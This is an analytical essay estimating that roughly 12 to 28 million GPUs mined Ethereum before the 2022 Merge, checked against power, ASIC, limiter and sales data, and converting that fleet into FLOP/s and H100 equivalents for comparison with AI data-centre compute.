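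McDonald checked the 109 watts per card against data from Nanopool. The median identifiable worker there used an estimated 647 watts, close to the 654 watts that six such cards would draw, but this match supports his figure only if the median worker had six cards. He also found a cluster of Nanopool workers around 550 MH/s, which he interpreted as six-card rigs too. Six cards producing 550 MH/s would average 92 MH/s each, nearly twice the speed that his efficiency and wattage figures imply. Nine cards at about 60 MH/s or twelve at 46 MH/s would explain the cluster equally well. Calculating the average per card from worker speeds requires knowing how many cards each rig had.

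### Other estimates of the network's power

Three other groups estimated power or efficiency shortly before the Merge. None published a card count with its estimate, so the last column below shows each result, minus overheads, divided by the same 109 watts.

| Source | Date in 2022 | Power | Cards at 109 W each |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald | 14 September | 2.45 GW | 16.8 million |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 14 September | 2.44 GW | 17.8 million |
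| Luxor | 6 September | 2.23 GW | 17.9–20.4 million |
| CCRI | August | 2.57 GW | 17.6–23.5 million |

The last two rows have ranges because it is unclear how much overhead their figures include. The lower counts assume that Luxor's figure includes power supply losses and the power used by the rest of the rig, and that CCRI's includes all of McDonald's overheads. The higher counts assume that the cards used all the power.

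The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance started with a list of almost 100 mining devices. For each day, it assumes that miners made equal use of every device that could cover its electricity cost at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An obscure card therefore affects the result as much as an RTX 3070. The centre calls equal use unlikely, because manufacturers don't make all models in equal numbers. It took its allowances for power supplies and rig components from McDonald, so the two estimates share some inputs.

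*How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?* (Harper and Vera, 2022) gives an average of 2.55 joules per million guesses, calculated from the business data of Luxor, a company that ran an Ethereum mining pool. At 874 TH/s, that comes to 2.23 GW. This is the only one of the four estimates based on a company's customers instead of published benchmarks, but those customers may not have been typical miners. The average covers "ETH mining hardware" in general, so it may include some ASICs.

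Luxor's figure is equivalent to 0.39 MH/s per watt. McDonald found a similar efficiency at the mining company Hut 8, which bought enough GPUs in 2021 for 1.6 TH/s. He calculated 0.4 MH/s per watt at the plug. (His paper gives the company's power as 4 GW, but the calculation only works with 4 megawatts.)

CCRI estimated that Ethereum used 22.9 TWh of electricity a year by working out which types of hardware could mine profitably and how many devices the hashrate required. It acknowledges that the choice of devices strongly influences the result. ConsenSys, a large Ethereum software company, commissioned the study to show how much electricity the Merge would save.

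A fifth estimate is far higher, at about 78 TWh a year in September 2022. Alex de Vries, who runs the website Digiconomist, calculated it by assuming that miners spent a certain share of their income on electricity. According to CCRI, that share was almost 100% by then. Converting the estimate in the same way as McDonald's would give 61 million cards averaging 14 MH/s, less than half the speed of an RX 580. Few cards that slow had enough memory to mine in 2022. The assumption about spending also looks wrong, since 2.44 GW at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $5.9 million a day, about a quarter of what miners were earning.

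The other four estimates agree well on power. Their agreement on the number of cards is weaker evidence, because all four use the same 109-watt figure.

### ASICs

All of these counts are too high because they attribute the whole hashrate to graphics cards, when some of it came from ASICs. Bitmain's Antminer E9 ran at 2,400 MH/s on 1,920 watts, according to ChainCatcher, which matches the hashrate of 40 RTX 3070s or 80 RX 580s. Ten thousand E9s would have supplied less than 3% of the network's hashrate, but dividing their output by 50 MH/s per card would add 480,000 nonexistent cards to the count.

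DSHR's Blog's *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (2022) dates the E9's launch to July 2022, two months before the end of mining, and describes a network of mostly GPUs and a few E9s. Earlier machines were less powerful. Innosilicon advertised its A10 at 500 MH/s, but McDonald found a miner running over 300 of them at a median speed of 374 MH/s. He also found more than 500 machines made by Linzhi among the Nanopool names. ChainCatcher reports that, starting in 2021, some miners switched to ASICs to protect themselves against falling prices. At least one listed company, BIT Mining, mined Ethereum with ASICs instead of GPUs, according to The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022).

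There is no sound estimate of ASICs' total share of the hashrate. *EIP-1057* warned that they might supply 40%, but it was a proposal to make ASICs less useful, and its warning concerned an earlier generation of machines. The Block's *Bitmain's marquee Ethereum miner will soon be obsolete* reported that the growing DAG was about to stop Bitmain's E3 from mining Ethereum, so the E3 can't have contributed much in 2022. In 2019, The Block's *'Proposition ProgPow' faces community concerns* called the share difficult to assess accurately. The Cambridge researchers looked for a study of ASIC manufacturers' market shares on Ethereum and found none. Kiffer and colleagues state that ASICs were "not prominent", and CCRI writes that most of the hashrate "is believed" to come from GPUs, but neither gives a percentage.

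Ethereum Classic's hashrate after the Merge gives a rough upper limit on the hashrate of Ethereum's ASICs. These machines could only mine Ethash or a close variant, and Ethereum Classic was by far the largest network they could still mine. They also used less electricity per guess than most cards, so their owners had more reason to continue when income fell. Harper and Vera calculated that with electricity at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, an ASIC using 1.57 joules per million guesses could break even on Ethereum Classic until that network reached 460 TH/s. For hardware of average efficiency, the break-even point was 282 TH/s.

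By November 2022, Ethereum Classic had fallen to about 125 to 135 TH/s and was increasingly dominated by ASICs, according to CoinDesk's *Ex-Ethereum Miners Token Hop to Stay Alive After the Merge* (2022). If all of that hashrate came from ASICs that had previously mined Ethereum, they would have made up 14 to 15% of Ethereum's 874 TH/s. The true share was probably lower, because Ethereum Classic already had about 50 TH/s before the Merge and some GPUs were still mining it afterward. Subtracting the 50 TH/s leaves 9 to 10%. Both figures could be too low if many owners of older ASICs had switched them off by November or moved them to smaller Ethereum offshoots.

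Luxor's valuations are weak evidence of the ASIC share. Harper and Vera put all Ethereum mining hardware at $8 billion, while Harper (2022), in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, put the GPUs at $7.19 billion, which would leave about 10% for ASICs. But the gap may have nothing to do with ASICs, because card prices were falling week by week and Luxor's chief operating officer gave The Block a figure of $7.9 billion for GPUs alone.

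If ASICs supplied 15% of the hashrate, the number of cards would be 15% lower. At 50 MH/s per card, it would fall from 17.5 million to 14.9 million.

### Nvidia's hashrate limiter

Two other effects make the count too low. The first is that Nvidia deliberately slowed some of its cards. In February 2021, during the graphics card shortage, it announced that the new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at a reduced speed. It extended the limit to the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti in May. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling explained for Nvidia that the limit halved the hashrate and applied only to newly manufactured cards, which were labelled "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR). AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* lists no limited version of the RTX 3090.

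The limiter depended on firmware on the card and a matching driver that detected Ethereum mining. An RTX 3070 with the limiter fully working would have run at about 30 MH/s, so anyone who assumed 60 MH/s per card would count two such cards as one.

Miners soon got around part of the restriction. TechPowerUp reported that an update to the mining program NBMiner raised limited cards from 50% to about 70% of full speed, or 42 MH/s for an RTX 3070. Nvidia then undid some of these gains with new drivers, according to Tom's Hardware's *How to Optimize Your GPU for Ethereum Mining (Updated)*. A few weeks after the Merge, Nvidia removed the limiter, and one user's RTX 3080 Ti doubled its speed to 112 MH/s. TechPowerUp noted that reaching this speed had previously required mining software that circumvented the limiter, so at least some limited cards could already run at full speed before Nvidia removed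 it.

The effect on the count was probably modest. If a fifth of the fleet consisted of limited cards running at 70%, the average speed would be 6% lower and the count about 6% higher. McDonald's figures already include part of this correction because some of these cards are in the user-submitted benchmarks, but the Cambridge model leaves out all LHR versions to avoid counting the same model twice.

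### Part-time miners

The other effect comes from people who mined for only part of the day, such as gamers who used their PCs in the evening. The daily average counts each of their cards as a fraction of one.

McDonald's data suggest that part-time mining on gaming PCs would add at most about a million cards to the total. On Nanopool, workers below 100 MH/s, which mostly had a single card, supplied only 3% of the hashrate. If the whole network was similar, these workers supplied 26 TH/s at the Merge, equivalent to about 520,000 cards of 50 MH/s running all day. If they all mined for only eight hours a day, there would have been about 1.6 million cards. Larger rigs existed only to mine, and their owners had little reason to leave them off while mining was profitable.

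### Where the figure of 20 million comes from

The round figure of 20 million GPUs that circulated after the Merge seems to come from Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022), published on the day of the switch. The article converts a hashrate of 900 TH/s into about 9.5 million RTX 3080s, then raises the estimate to probably closer to 20 million, "give or take", because many of the real cards were older and slower. This doubling is a judgment unsupported by data on the mix of cards, and it implies an average of 45 MH/s per card.

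Two days later, Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) also stated "roughly 20 million GPUs" as fact, without a source or calculation, so it adds no evidence for the number.

Mark D'Aria, head of the used GPU retailer BitPro, used a much lower number, 10 million GPUs. CryptoSlate's *GPU mining could eventually be profitable* quotes his calculation of what miners would earn if that many cards moved to other coins after the Merge. The network was then running at about 1,140 TH/s, so 10 million cards would have had to average 114 MH/s, almost the speed of an RTX 3090, which the HiveOS shares rule out. D'Aria described his scenario as oversimplified, and a round number was good enough for his point about income.

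### A range for the number of cards

An average between 40 and 60 MH/s per card fits the evidence best. The upper end comes from the HiveOS shares, because a higher average would require the cards other than RTX 3070s and RX 580s to be faster than an RTX 3070.

The lower end also comes from HiveOS. McDonald calculated an efficiency of 0.337 MH/s per watt for its users in November 2021, which at 109 watts means 37 MH/s per card. The network ran at about 747 TH/s at the time, equivalent to 20 million such cards. By May 2022 it had gained 380 TH/s. If the additional cards averaged 60 MH/s, there were about 6 million of them, and they raised the average to 42 MH/s. As the hashrate fell again over the summer, the least efficient cards were probably among the first that miners shut off, which would have raised the average further.

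If cards averaged 60 MH/s and ASICs supplied 15% of the hashrate, 12 million graphics cards were mining Ethereum in the week before the Merge. With 40 MH/s and no ASICs, there were 22 million. A middle case of 50 MH/s and 7.5% from ASICs gives 16 million. Correcting for limited and part-time cards would raise this by perhaps one or two million, while a higher average wattage would lower it by a similar amount.

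Etherscan recorded a peak hashrate of 1,127 TH/s on 13 May 2022. The same assumptions give 16 to 28 million cards for that day, with 21 million in the middle case. The popular figure of 20 million is close to that middle estimate, but Tom's Hardware applied it to September, where it falls toward the high end of the range.

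## Checking the count against sales

Every count in the previous section starts from the hashrate. Shipments and sales of new cards provide a check that doesn't use the blockchain. Sales figures cover the cards bought in a given period, while the hashrate reflects the cards running on a given day, so the fair comparison is between the cards miners bought and the hashrate Ethereum gained over the same months.

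### Graphics boards without PCs

The market research firm Jon Peddie Research has tracked shipments of graphics boards since 1985. One of its measures is the attach rate, the number of boards shipped for every 100 PCs. Peddie reports in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales* that the rate fell from 100% in the 1980s to about 34% in 2014, then jumped to as much as 70% during the first mining boom. It later dropped to 25% and rose back to 50% by mid-2021.

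People who build mining rigs buy boards but no PCs, so Peddie's model subtracts the normal attach rate from the current one and treats the excess as mining. For the first quarter of 2021, it attributed about 25% of boards to miners and speculators, or roughly 700,000 high-end and midrange boards worth $500 million. Those figures imply an average of about $714 per board and total shipments of about 2.8 million boards in those two classes.

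The attach rates suggest a share larger than 25%. If the normal rate was 25 boards per 100 PCs and the actual rate was 50, half of the 2.8 million boards, or 1.4 million, were excess. A 25% share would be right if the normal rate was 37.5. Peddie doesn't say exactly which rates went into the estimate for that quarter.

The model misses gamers who mine in their spare time, whom Peddie calls casual miners, because their boards go into ordinary PCs. It also misses amateurs who buy a whole PC to mine with, and older boards that miners buy second-hand. It can't separate miners from speculators, either. Peddie describes people who used bots to buy up boards, then mined with them while offering them on eBay at a higher price. He considered the model less precise than it had been in 2017.

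The excess can also overstate the number of miners, because a gamer who puts a new board into an old PC adds to it just as a miner does. The normal rate allows for ordinary upgrades, but Nvidia and AMD both released much faster cards in late 2020, so upgrades were probably above normal.

### Fifteen billion dollars

The other widely quoted estimate comes from BitPro, which buys and refurbishes mining hardware. It told Bloomberg in 2022 that Ethereum miners had spent about $15 billion on GPUs over the previous 18 months. The figure excludes the other parts of a rig. According to Cibean's *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards*, it also excludes cards that people used for both gaming and mining.

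Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* converted this sum into cards. Jon Peddie Research had put 2021 sales of desktop graphics cards at $51.8 billion for 49.0 million units, an average of about $1,056. So:

$15 billion ÷ $1,056 = 14.2 million cards

About 73.6 million desktop cards shipped between October 2020 and March 2022, so miners would have bought 19% of them. Tom's Hardware puts the share at about 10% because it also counts laptop graphics chips, which make up roughly half of all discrete GPUs (those separate from the main processor). Kiffer and colleagues may well be citing this estimate.

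Neither percentage shows how hard miners made it for gamers to find a card. Several commenters objected that 10% could not explain months of empty shelves. One pointed out that the total includes cheap models such as the GT 730, which miners didn't want. Miners' share of the cards that could mine well was certainly higher than 19%, but the shipment totals don't show by how much.

The card count depends heavily on the average price used. Cibean, also citing Jon Peddie Research, gives an average of almost $800 for 2021, at which $15 billion would buy about 19 million cards. At the $714 implied by Peddie's estimate for early 2021, it would buy 21 million. The average price miners paid could differ from these averages, since they avoided the cheapest cards but often paid resellers' prices for the rest.

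Neither article explains how BitPro arrived at $15 billion. If BitPro derived the figure from the hashrate and card prices, comparing it with the hashrate would be partly circular.

### What Nvidia could count

Nvidia sold its chips to graphics card makers, which sold the cards to distributors, so it couldn't tell who ended up with the cards. On a call with investors in February 2021, Nvidia (2021) attributed the recent rise in Ethereum's hashrate to old hardware that owners had switched back on and new sales of GPUs and ASICs. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said analysts estimated that mining had contributed $100 million to $300 million to revenue in the quarter that had just ended. CoinDesk's *Nvidia Estimates Ethereum Miners Contributed 2%-6% of Q4 Revenue* reported this range as the company's own estimate.

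To make some of the demand visible, Nvidia launched a line of cards for miners, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs), which had no display outputs. It promised to report their revenue every quarter.

| Approximate months | Nvidia's forecast | CMP revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February–April 2021 | $50 million | $155 million |
| May–July 2021 | $400 million | $266 million |
| August–October 2021 | – | $105 million |
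| November 2021–January 2022 | – | $24 million |
| February–April 2022 | – | "nominal" |

The first two results come from Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call* and Blockworks' *With Slow Mining Sales is Nvidia an Ethereum Macro Proxy?*. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* gives the next two, along with a total of $550 million for the fiscal year. The last comes from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*.

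Hut 8's purchase of 1.6 TH/s of GPUs provides a price for converting this revenue into hashrate. The company paid $30 million, according to McDonald, or $18.75 per MH/s. At that price, $550 million buys 29 TH/s, the output of about 490,000 RTX 3070s. The real figure could be somewhat higher, because Nvidia's revenue excludes any markup that miners paid to dealers.

Mining cards account for very little of the boom. Between early November 2021 and May 2022, the network grew from 747 to 1,127 TH/s while Nvidia earned almost nothing from mining cards. Nearly all of that growth must have come from other hardware, including gaming cards, which brought in $12.5 billion for the fiscal year. Nvidia said it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its GPUs.

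The same problem led to Nvidia's settlement with the SEC over its 2017 results. Gaming revenue had risen 52% year on year in one quarter and 25% in the next. The SEC's *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022) found that Nvidia disclosed its revenue from special mining cards but not mining's part in this growth, which gave investors the false impression that mining had no meaningful effect on gaming sales. Nvidia's sales staff, particularly in China, had reported that it did. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

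The order doesn't include a count of the gaming cards that went to miners. According to the order, Nvidia could not track these purchases, so even its internal figures were estimates based on various assumptions. Revenue from special mining cards was a poor guide to miners' total purchases in both booms.

### The first quarter of 2021

The hashrate grew much faster in early 2021 than Peddie's 700,000 boards can explain. Playsted's review of the year for the mining pool F2Pool, *Hashrate flows* (2020), gives 285 TH/s for 31 December 2020. F2Pool's *Bitcoin difficulty and hashrate hit new all-time highs* (2021) reports a record of about 470 TH/s on 23 March. The increase of about 185 TH/s in twelve weeks equals the hashrate of 3.1 million RTX 3070s.

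Another data series shows almost the same growth. ForkLog reported that the hashrate had risen 93% since the start of the year, including a 16.4% rise in April. Dividing 1.93 by 1.164 gives 1.66, so the hashrate rose about 66% in the first quarter, compared with 65% in the F2Pool figures.

To supply the 185 TH/s of growth, 700,000 cards would have needed to run at 264 MH/s each, more than twice the speed of an RTX 3090. At 60 MH/s each, they would have added 42 TH/s, less than a quarter of the growth. Twice as many cards, 1.4 million, would have added 84 TH/s at that speed, still less than half.

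Older cards explain part of the gap, because they could add to Ethereum's hashrate without anyone buying a card. According to Playsted, some mining software let 4 GB cards keep mining Ethereum at a lower speed after the DAG outgrew their memory, and much of the hashrate that had moved to other coins began to return.

Cards that miners had bought earlier also played a role. In November 2020, an executive at the hosting company BitRiver told The Block that industrial miners in China had been accumulating GPU rigs since that year's boom in decentralized finance (trading and lending through programs on Ethereum). The hashrate was about 285 TH/s at the end of both November and December, although the price of ether was rising. New cards may only have been replacing the 4 GB cards that were leaving. If so, the growth in early 2021 includes some purchases from 2020.

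Old cards probably did not fill the whole gap, though. The missing 143 TH/s was half the hashrate of the entire network at the start of the year. Supplying it would take 4.8 million RX 580s at full speed, and the 4 GB cards were running below full speed.

Gamers who mined in their spare time probably contributed much less. McDonald's data suggest that single-card machines supplied 3% of the hashrate, which would be about 14 TH/s in March 2021. Even if all of these gamers had started mining that quarter, they would account for only a tenth of the gap.

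ASICs could have added a similar amount or somewhat more. If they supplied 15% of the growth, they added 28 TH/s, equivalent to 56,000 machines of 500 MH/s each. Such machines were already on sale, but the founder of the rig maker Panda Miner told Playsted that many of the new models might not arrive until May. He thought ASICs might eventually reach half of Ethereum's hashrate, far above the share that Ethereum Classic's hashrate after the Merge suggests.

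Resold cards are harder to assess. Sales between miners add nothing to the total, but a gamer's old card adds hashrate when a miner buys it. The attach-rate model sometimes gives the right number for these gamer-to-miner sales by accident, because it counts the gamer's replacement card as a board without a PC.

Even if all these explanations are right, miners probably added many more than 700,000 new cards. BitPro's estimate, as converted by Tom's Hardware, averages 2.4 million cards per quarter. At 60 MH/s each, those cards would add 142 TH/s, leaving a much more plausible 43 TH/s for returning cards, gamers and ASICs. Peddie's percentage also fits the growth better than his card count does, if it applies to every desktop card. Shipments averaged 12.3 million desktop cards per quarter in 2021, and 25% of that is 3.1 million, enough to account for all of the growth. But this total includes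 many cheap cards, and Peddie's estimate covers only high-end and midrange ones.

### The whole boom

A longer period gives a better test because cards that left and came back cancel out. Between July and early November 2021, The Block recorded a rise of about 282 TH/s, equivalent to the output of 4.7 million RTX 3070s, but well over half of that rise only restored what the network had lost after China's ban.

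The network gained 842 TH/s between late 2020 and May 2022, when Etherscan recorded a high of 1,127 TH/s. The Block's *ETH price crosses $500, Ethereum hashrate reaches a new all-time high* gives a seven-day average of 256 TH/s for an earlier date in November 2020, and starting from there raises the gain only slightly, to 871 TH/s. The May record came about six weeks after the end of the period that Tom's Hardware used, so a few of the cards behind it may have been bought after that period ended.

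| Sales estimate | Cards | Hashrate gained | Speed needed per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peddie, first quarter of 2021 | 0.7 million | 185 TH/s | 264 MH/s |
| BitPro's $15 billion at $1,056 per card | 14.2 million | 842 TH/s | 59 MH/s |
| BitPro's $15 billion at $800 per card | 18.8 million | 842 TH/s | 45 MH/s |

Both versions of BitPro's estimate give realistic speeds per card, and the first almost exactly matches the speed of an RTX 3070. If Peddie's figure of 700,000 cards in one quarter had been typical of all six, miners would have bought only 4.2 million cards, and each would have needed to run at 200 MH/s.

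The price Hut 8 paid provides a check that doesn't require an average price per card. At $18.75 per MH/s, 842 TH/s would cost $15.8 billion, very close to BitPro's figure. Some of that agreement must be luck, since the estimate relies on one company's purchase and card prices changed a lot during the boom.

The gain in hashrate is also a net figure. If 100 TH/s of older hardware left for good, new hardware had to supply 942 TH/s, and 14.2 million cards would have needed to average 66 MH/s. ASICs would lower the required average, to 50 MH/s if they supplied 15% of the net gain.

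Nvidia's hashrate limiter makes the higher card count more plausible. By early 2022, nearly all the current-generation desktop gaming cards Nvidia shipped had the limiter, and some new AMD cards, such as the RX 6600 XT, were slow at mining even without one. An average of 45 MH/s across all the cards miners bought is therefore at least as likely as 59 MH/s.

These purchases added to the cards already mining. At 30 MH/s each, the 285 TH/s of late 2020 represented 9.5 million cards. If no old cards left, adding 14.2 or 18.8 million new ones gives a total of 23.7 or 28.3 million. The estimate from hashrate alone was 16 to 28 million at the May 2022 peak. Some old cards certainly left, so the sales figures are compatible with most of that range, but they would be hard to reconcile with a fleet of only a few million.

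The money spent also roughly matches Harper's valuation of $7.19 billion for the mining GPUs at the Merge. Prices for the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 fell by about 60% between August 2021 and August 2022. The same fall would reduce $15 billion of cards to $6 billion, leaving $1.2 billion for everything miners had bought before the boom. Harper also calculates that mining GPUs made up 30% of the GPU market, but this divides the value of all the cards miners owned by one year of industry sales, so it isn't a share of the cards sold.

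## How much arithmetic the fleet could do

The hashrate determines the fleet's memory bandwidth closely but the number of cards only loosely. Its arithmetic capacity falls in between, and estimating it requires the specifications of the cards:

fleet FLOP/s = network hashrate × (a card's FP32 speed ÷ the same card's hashrate)

The table applies this to eight card models that miners used. The FP32 speeds are rated peaks in trillions of FLOP/s (TFLOP/s), and the hashrates are typical tuned speeds. The last column assumes that the whole network, at 874 TH/s in the week before the Merge, ran only on cards of that model.

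| Card | FP32 speed (TFLOP/s) | Hashrate (MH/s) | TFLOP/s per MH/s | Whole fleet (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Radeon VII | 13.4 | 93 | 0.14 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Nvidia GTX 1660 Super | 5.0 | 31 | 0.16 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| AMD RX 5700 XT | 9.8 | 54 | 0.18 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| AMD RX 580 | 6.2 | 30 | 0.21 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 Ti | 16.2 | 60 | 0.27 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | 35.6 | 121 | 0.29 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
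| Nvidia RTX 3080 | 29.8 | 98 | 0.30 | 2.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Nvidia RTX 3070 | 20.3 | 60 | 0.34 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ |

Kiffer and colleagues listed twelve cards that mining guides recommended in 2022. Four are in the table, and of the other eight, only the RX 6900 XT, at about 0.36, falls outside the table's range.

### Why the mix of cards matters less here

A fleet made up entirely of RX 580s would have had 29 million cards, and one of RTX 3090s would have had 7 million, because an RTX 3090 mines four times as fast. The arithmetic capacity of the two fleets differs much less, by a factor of 1.4, because an RTX 3090 also does arithmetic almost six times as fast as an RX 580.

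The ratio in the table compares a card's arithmetic speed with its memory bandwidth. An RX 580 could do about 206,000 floating-point operations in the time it took to make one Ethash guess. Each guess reads 8,192 bytes, so the card could do about 25 operations per byte. Games need both arithmetic and bandwidth, so manufacturers don't pair a very fast processor with very slow memory, or the reverse. The Radeon VII has the lowest ratio in the table because its memory was unusually fast for a gaming card.

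A mixed fleet falls somewhere between the extremes. Suppose that half the hashrate came from RTX 30 cards at 0.30 TFLOP/s per MH/s and half from older cards at 0.20, and that ASICs supplied 7.5% of the total, as in the middle case for the number of cards:

874 million MH/s × 0.925 × 0.25 TFLOP/s per MH/s = 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

At an average of 12.5 TFLOP/s each, 16 million cards could do 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The estimate ranges from 1.7 to 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s if newer cards supplied between 30 and 70% of the hashrate and ASICs between 0 and 15%. For the hashrate peak in May 2022, the middle estimate is 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

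Nvidia's hashrate limiter slowed mining but not ordinary arithmetic, so the fleet's true arithmetic capacity was somewhat higher than the middle case. An RTX 3070 limited to 42 MH/s had 0.48 TFLOP/s for every MH/s it contributed. If such cards supplied a fifth of the hashrate, the fleet's capacity was about 12% higher.

### What peak FP32 leaves out

These are peak speeds, which a card reaches only if every arithmetic unit finishes a multiplication and an addition on every clock cycle. Few programs come close. Adding two long lists of 32-bit numbers, for example, moves 12 bytes for each addition, because the card reads two numbers and writes one. An RTX 3070 with 448 GB/s of memory bandwidth can do 37 billion of these additions a second, which is 0.2% of its peak. Multiplying large matrices gets much closer to the peak because the card can use each number many times after reading it.

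Peak figures also overstate the practical speed of the RTX 30 series. Nvidia doubled the number of FP32 units in these cards partly by letting the units that handle whole numbers also do floating-point work. Programs that need both kinds of arithmetic, including most games, therefore cannot reach the full rate. The RTX 3070 runs games about as fast as the older RTX 2080 Ti, although its peak speed is 20.3 TFLOP/s and the 2080 Ti's is 13.4. Scaling the newer cards' 0.30 down by the same proportion gives 0.20, about the same as an RX 580. So for game-like work, the mix of cards may have made almost no difference to the total.

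Miners usually lowered the processor's clock and voltage to save electricity, since memory limited the mining speed. McDonald found that cards drew about 74% of their nominal power while hashing. Restoring the settings takes minutes, but at full power the fleet would have needed about a third more electricity than it used for mining.

FP32 figures understate what the newer cards can do because they leave out the fastest arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX cards have tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once in low-precision formats. With 16-bit numbers, an RTX 3070's tensor cores can do 41 trillion operations a second, twice the card's FP32 speed, if they keep the running sums in 32 bits, as AI training usually requires. They can do 81 trillion with 16-bit sums, and 163 trillion with 8-bit whole numbers. Nvidia's GTX cards and the AMD cards in the table have no tensor cores,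 and an RX 580 gains no speed from lower precision.

### The fleet in H100 equivalents

The fleet's size in H100 equivalents depends heavily on the measure. The table uses the middle case above, with 0.60 trillion 16-bit or 2.4 trillion 8-bit operations per MH/s for the RTX 30 half of the hashrate and 0.20 trillion in every format for the older half. The figure for the older half slightly understates what the RTX 20 series and a few others could do.

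| Measure | One H100, per second | Ethereum fleet, per second | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 arithmetic | 67 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 3.0 million |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB | 6.6 billion GB | 2.0 million |
| 8-bit matrix arithmetic | 1,979 trillion | 1.05 × 10²¹ | 530,000 |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 989 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 330,000 |

Varying the mix and the ASIC share in the same way gives 1.8 to 2.1 million H100 equivalents by bandwidth, 320,000 to 770,000 by 8-bit arithmetic and 240,000 to 420,000 by 16-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit and 16-bit results are more sensitive to the mix than the FP32 result because of tensor cores.

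Thirteen RX 580s match an H100's memory bandwidth, but it takes 160 to match its 16-bit arithmetic. For the RTX 3070, the numbers are 7.5 and 24. An H100 can do 295 16-bit operations for every byte it reads from memory, compared with about 91 for an RTX 3070 and 24 for an RX 580. Memory bandwidth is expensive to add, and AI companies were willing to pay for a chip that multiplied matrices far faster than any game requires.

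For AI tasks limited by arithmetic, the fleet would have been equivalent to a few hundred thousand H100s at most, and for tasks limited by memory bandwidth, about two million. These figures ignore the cards' small memories and slow connections, which determine whether they could have done such work at all.

The figures usually quoted for AI data centres use the 8-bit measure. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of an H100. ("Dense" excludes a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed.) Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specifications. For comparison with Epoch AI's totals, the Ethereum fleet counts as about 530,000 H100 equivalents.

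### A share of all GPUs

The only published estimate of the world's total GPU computing capacity near the date of the Merge seems to be AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023). It gives 3.95 × 10²¹ FP32 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.40 to 7.71 × 10²¹. The Ethereum fleet's 2.0 × 10²⁰ is 5% of the central estimate. The share could be as low as 2%, using the low fleet estimate and the high world estimate, or as high as 17%, using the high fleet estimate and the low world estimate.

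AI Impacts built its total from money instead of chips. For each year, it multiplied three numbers, then added up the years:

spending on GPUs × FLOP/s per dollar × share of those GPUs still working

AI Impacts took its spending figures from consulting firms' reports on the size of the GPU market from 2017 to 2022, and used a trend line for other years. It took FLOP/s per dollar from a published dataset of GPU prices and speeds, and assumed that GPUs last six years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

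The low and high ends of the range change all three inputs at once. The low end uses the price trend for machine-learning GPUs, which offer less FP32 speed per dollar, and a three-year lifespan based on failures in a supercomputer. The high end uses the trend for the best-value GPUs and assumes that every GPU sold since 2010 still works. Both combinations are extreme, so the true figure probably lies well within the range if the market reports are sound.

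It is hard to tell whether the reports' revenue figures are sound, because the full reports are behind paywalls and AI Impacts could not establish exactly what they count. One sample suggested that they include graphics processors built into other chips, even those in Apple's devices. The method converts that revenue into FLOP/s using the prices of separate graphics cards. AI Impacts calls the lifespans it assumes "highly speculative", and in December 2024 it added a note that the estimate did not consider the difference between typical and maximum performance. This omission has little effect on the 5% share, because the figure for the Ethereum fleet is also a peak speed.

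The 2021 shortage may have introduced another error. If the spending figures include the inflated prices of those months, those dollars bought fewer FLOP/s than the trend implies, and the world total is too high.

As a plausibility check, AI Impacts also estimates that training PaLM, a large language model Google announced in 2022, would have used about 0.01% of the total for 64 days. But a total ten times smaller would make that share 0.1%, which sounds just as reasonable.

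Shipments provide a better test. Jon Peddie Research counted 49 million desktop cards in 2021, and roughly as many graphics chips went into laptops. If GPUs averaged 8 TFLOP/s, somewhat above an RX 580, a total of 3.95 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would require 490 million of them. That is five years of sales at the 2021 rate, which fits a six-year lifespan well. The average speed is a guess, and 2021 was a strong year for sales, but the total seems the right order of magnitude for separate GPUs.

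A share of around 5% is also consistent with miners having bought perhaps a fifth of new desktop cards during the boom, because the world total includes laptops, data centres and several earlier years of sales, where miners played a smaller part.

### Beside the data centres of 2022

The Ethereum fleet was large by the standards of AI computing in 2022. Google had just announced a data centre in Oklahoma with 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic, which it described as more than any other publicly available cluster. The fleet's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic was 36 times that of the data centre.

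The Ethereum fleet could do a little under half as much arithmetic as all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together, which had an estimated capacity of 7.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s of dense 16-bit arithmetic in the third quarter of 2022. This figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate of the installed base, which divided Nvidia's data-centre revenue among chip models in the proportions found in a list of known AI clusters, then subtracted chips that had probably failed. About 85% of the capacity came from the generation of the A100, the H100's predecessor, and most of the rest came from the older V100.

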